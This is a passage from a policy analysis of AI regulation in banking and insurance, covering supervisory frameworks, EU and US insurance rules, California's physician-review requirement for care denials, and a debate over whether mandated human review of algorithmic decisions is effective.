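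Banks already have to give reasons for refusals, and the framework states that AI does not change their legal obligations. The call for audits addresses a larger gap, because reasons for individual refusals do not reveal disparities between groups.

Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, objected that the framework omits the principle that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. He also found it inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary gives some support to the second point. According to the summary, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category or require a separate statement of how much AI risk a bank will accept, but the framework suggests that the board and senior management may adopt one.

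### Insurance

Insurance rules vary by product and by country. Car and home insurance fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, but in 2025 the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, issued an opinion on how existing law applies to insurers' AI systems outside that category. The opinion calls for measures on fairness, explanations and human oversight in proportion to the risk.

Many US states have adopted a model bulletin that the national association of state insurance regulators issued in 2023. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI, with controls that reflect the possible harm to consumers and how much people take part in the final decision. Colorado goes further with a 2021 law that prohibits unfair discrimination through insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data. The state's detailed rules first covered life insurance and later expanded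 to car and health insurance.

Since January 2025, California has allowed health insurers to refuse or reduce care as not medically necessary only if a licensed physician or another qualified health professional makes the decision. An AI system may not make it alone. The reviewer has to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, so a doctor who approved refusals in batches without opening the files would not meet the requirement. The rule might not cover a refusal over a billing code.

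### Whether the law should rely on a reviewer at all

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than not requiring it, because the requirement makes flawed systems seem acceptable. Of the 41 policies he examined, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial types of risk-assessment tool. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by computer, some emphasize that staff may depart from the system's output, and the strictest require meaningful human input.

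He argues that legislators turn to human review because they want an algorithm's consistency but worry about its errors and its inability to consider individual circumstances. They therefore permit the system on condition that a person oversees it. If that person can't do so reliably, the law allows the system to be used without removing the danger. The agency and its software vendor can then blame an employee for a bad decision that the system made likely.

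A lender may escape the restriction on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a reviewer with real influence, even if that reviewer has no way to detect an unfair proxy.

Green wants public agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. An agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification. He does not propose banning algorithms or fully automating decisions. He argues that adding a reviewer should not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

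Public approval would be hard to apply to a private bank, which has competitors and keeps its models confidential. A supervisor could still require evidence before launch, such as results from test files containing known errors. The AI Act's assessment of fundamental rights comes closest to such a requirement, but a lender only has to notify the regulator of the results, not wait for approval.

In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also questioned how far firms can rely on a human in the loop. The number of decisions alone is a concern, because a firm that cannot hire enough reviewers has to review only a sample or limit reviewers to a few seconds per case.

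There is still a good case for keeping the applicant's right to a reviewer. An applicant with a settlement letter that disproves a debt needs a person who can read it and change the decision. Monitoring might reveal that merged credit records are common, but it would not by itself correct that applicant's refusal. Green also acknowledges the argument that individual justice requires human judgement in decisions that depend on ethics and context, even if a general right to human decisions may be unwise.

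Abolishing the right to human review would remove one of the few ways to challenge a flawed model, and it would not make the model fairer. The problem Green identifies arises when a reviewer's presence exempts the firm from other duties. Lawmakers can avoid this by giving applicants a right to review regardless of who made the first decision, as the EU's consumer credit directive does, and by requiring firms to test their models' results whether or not a person signs each refusal.
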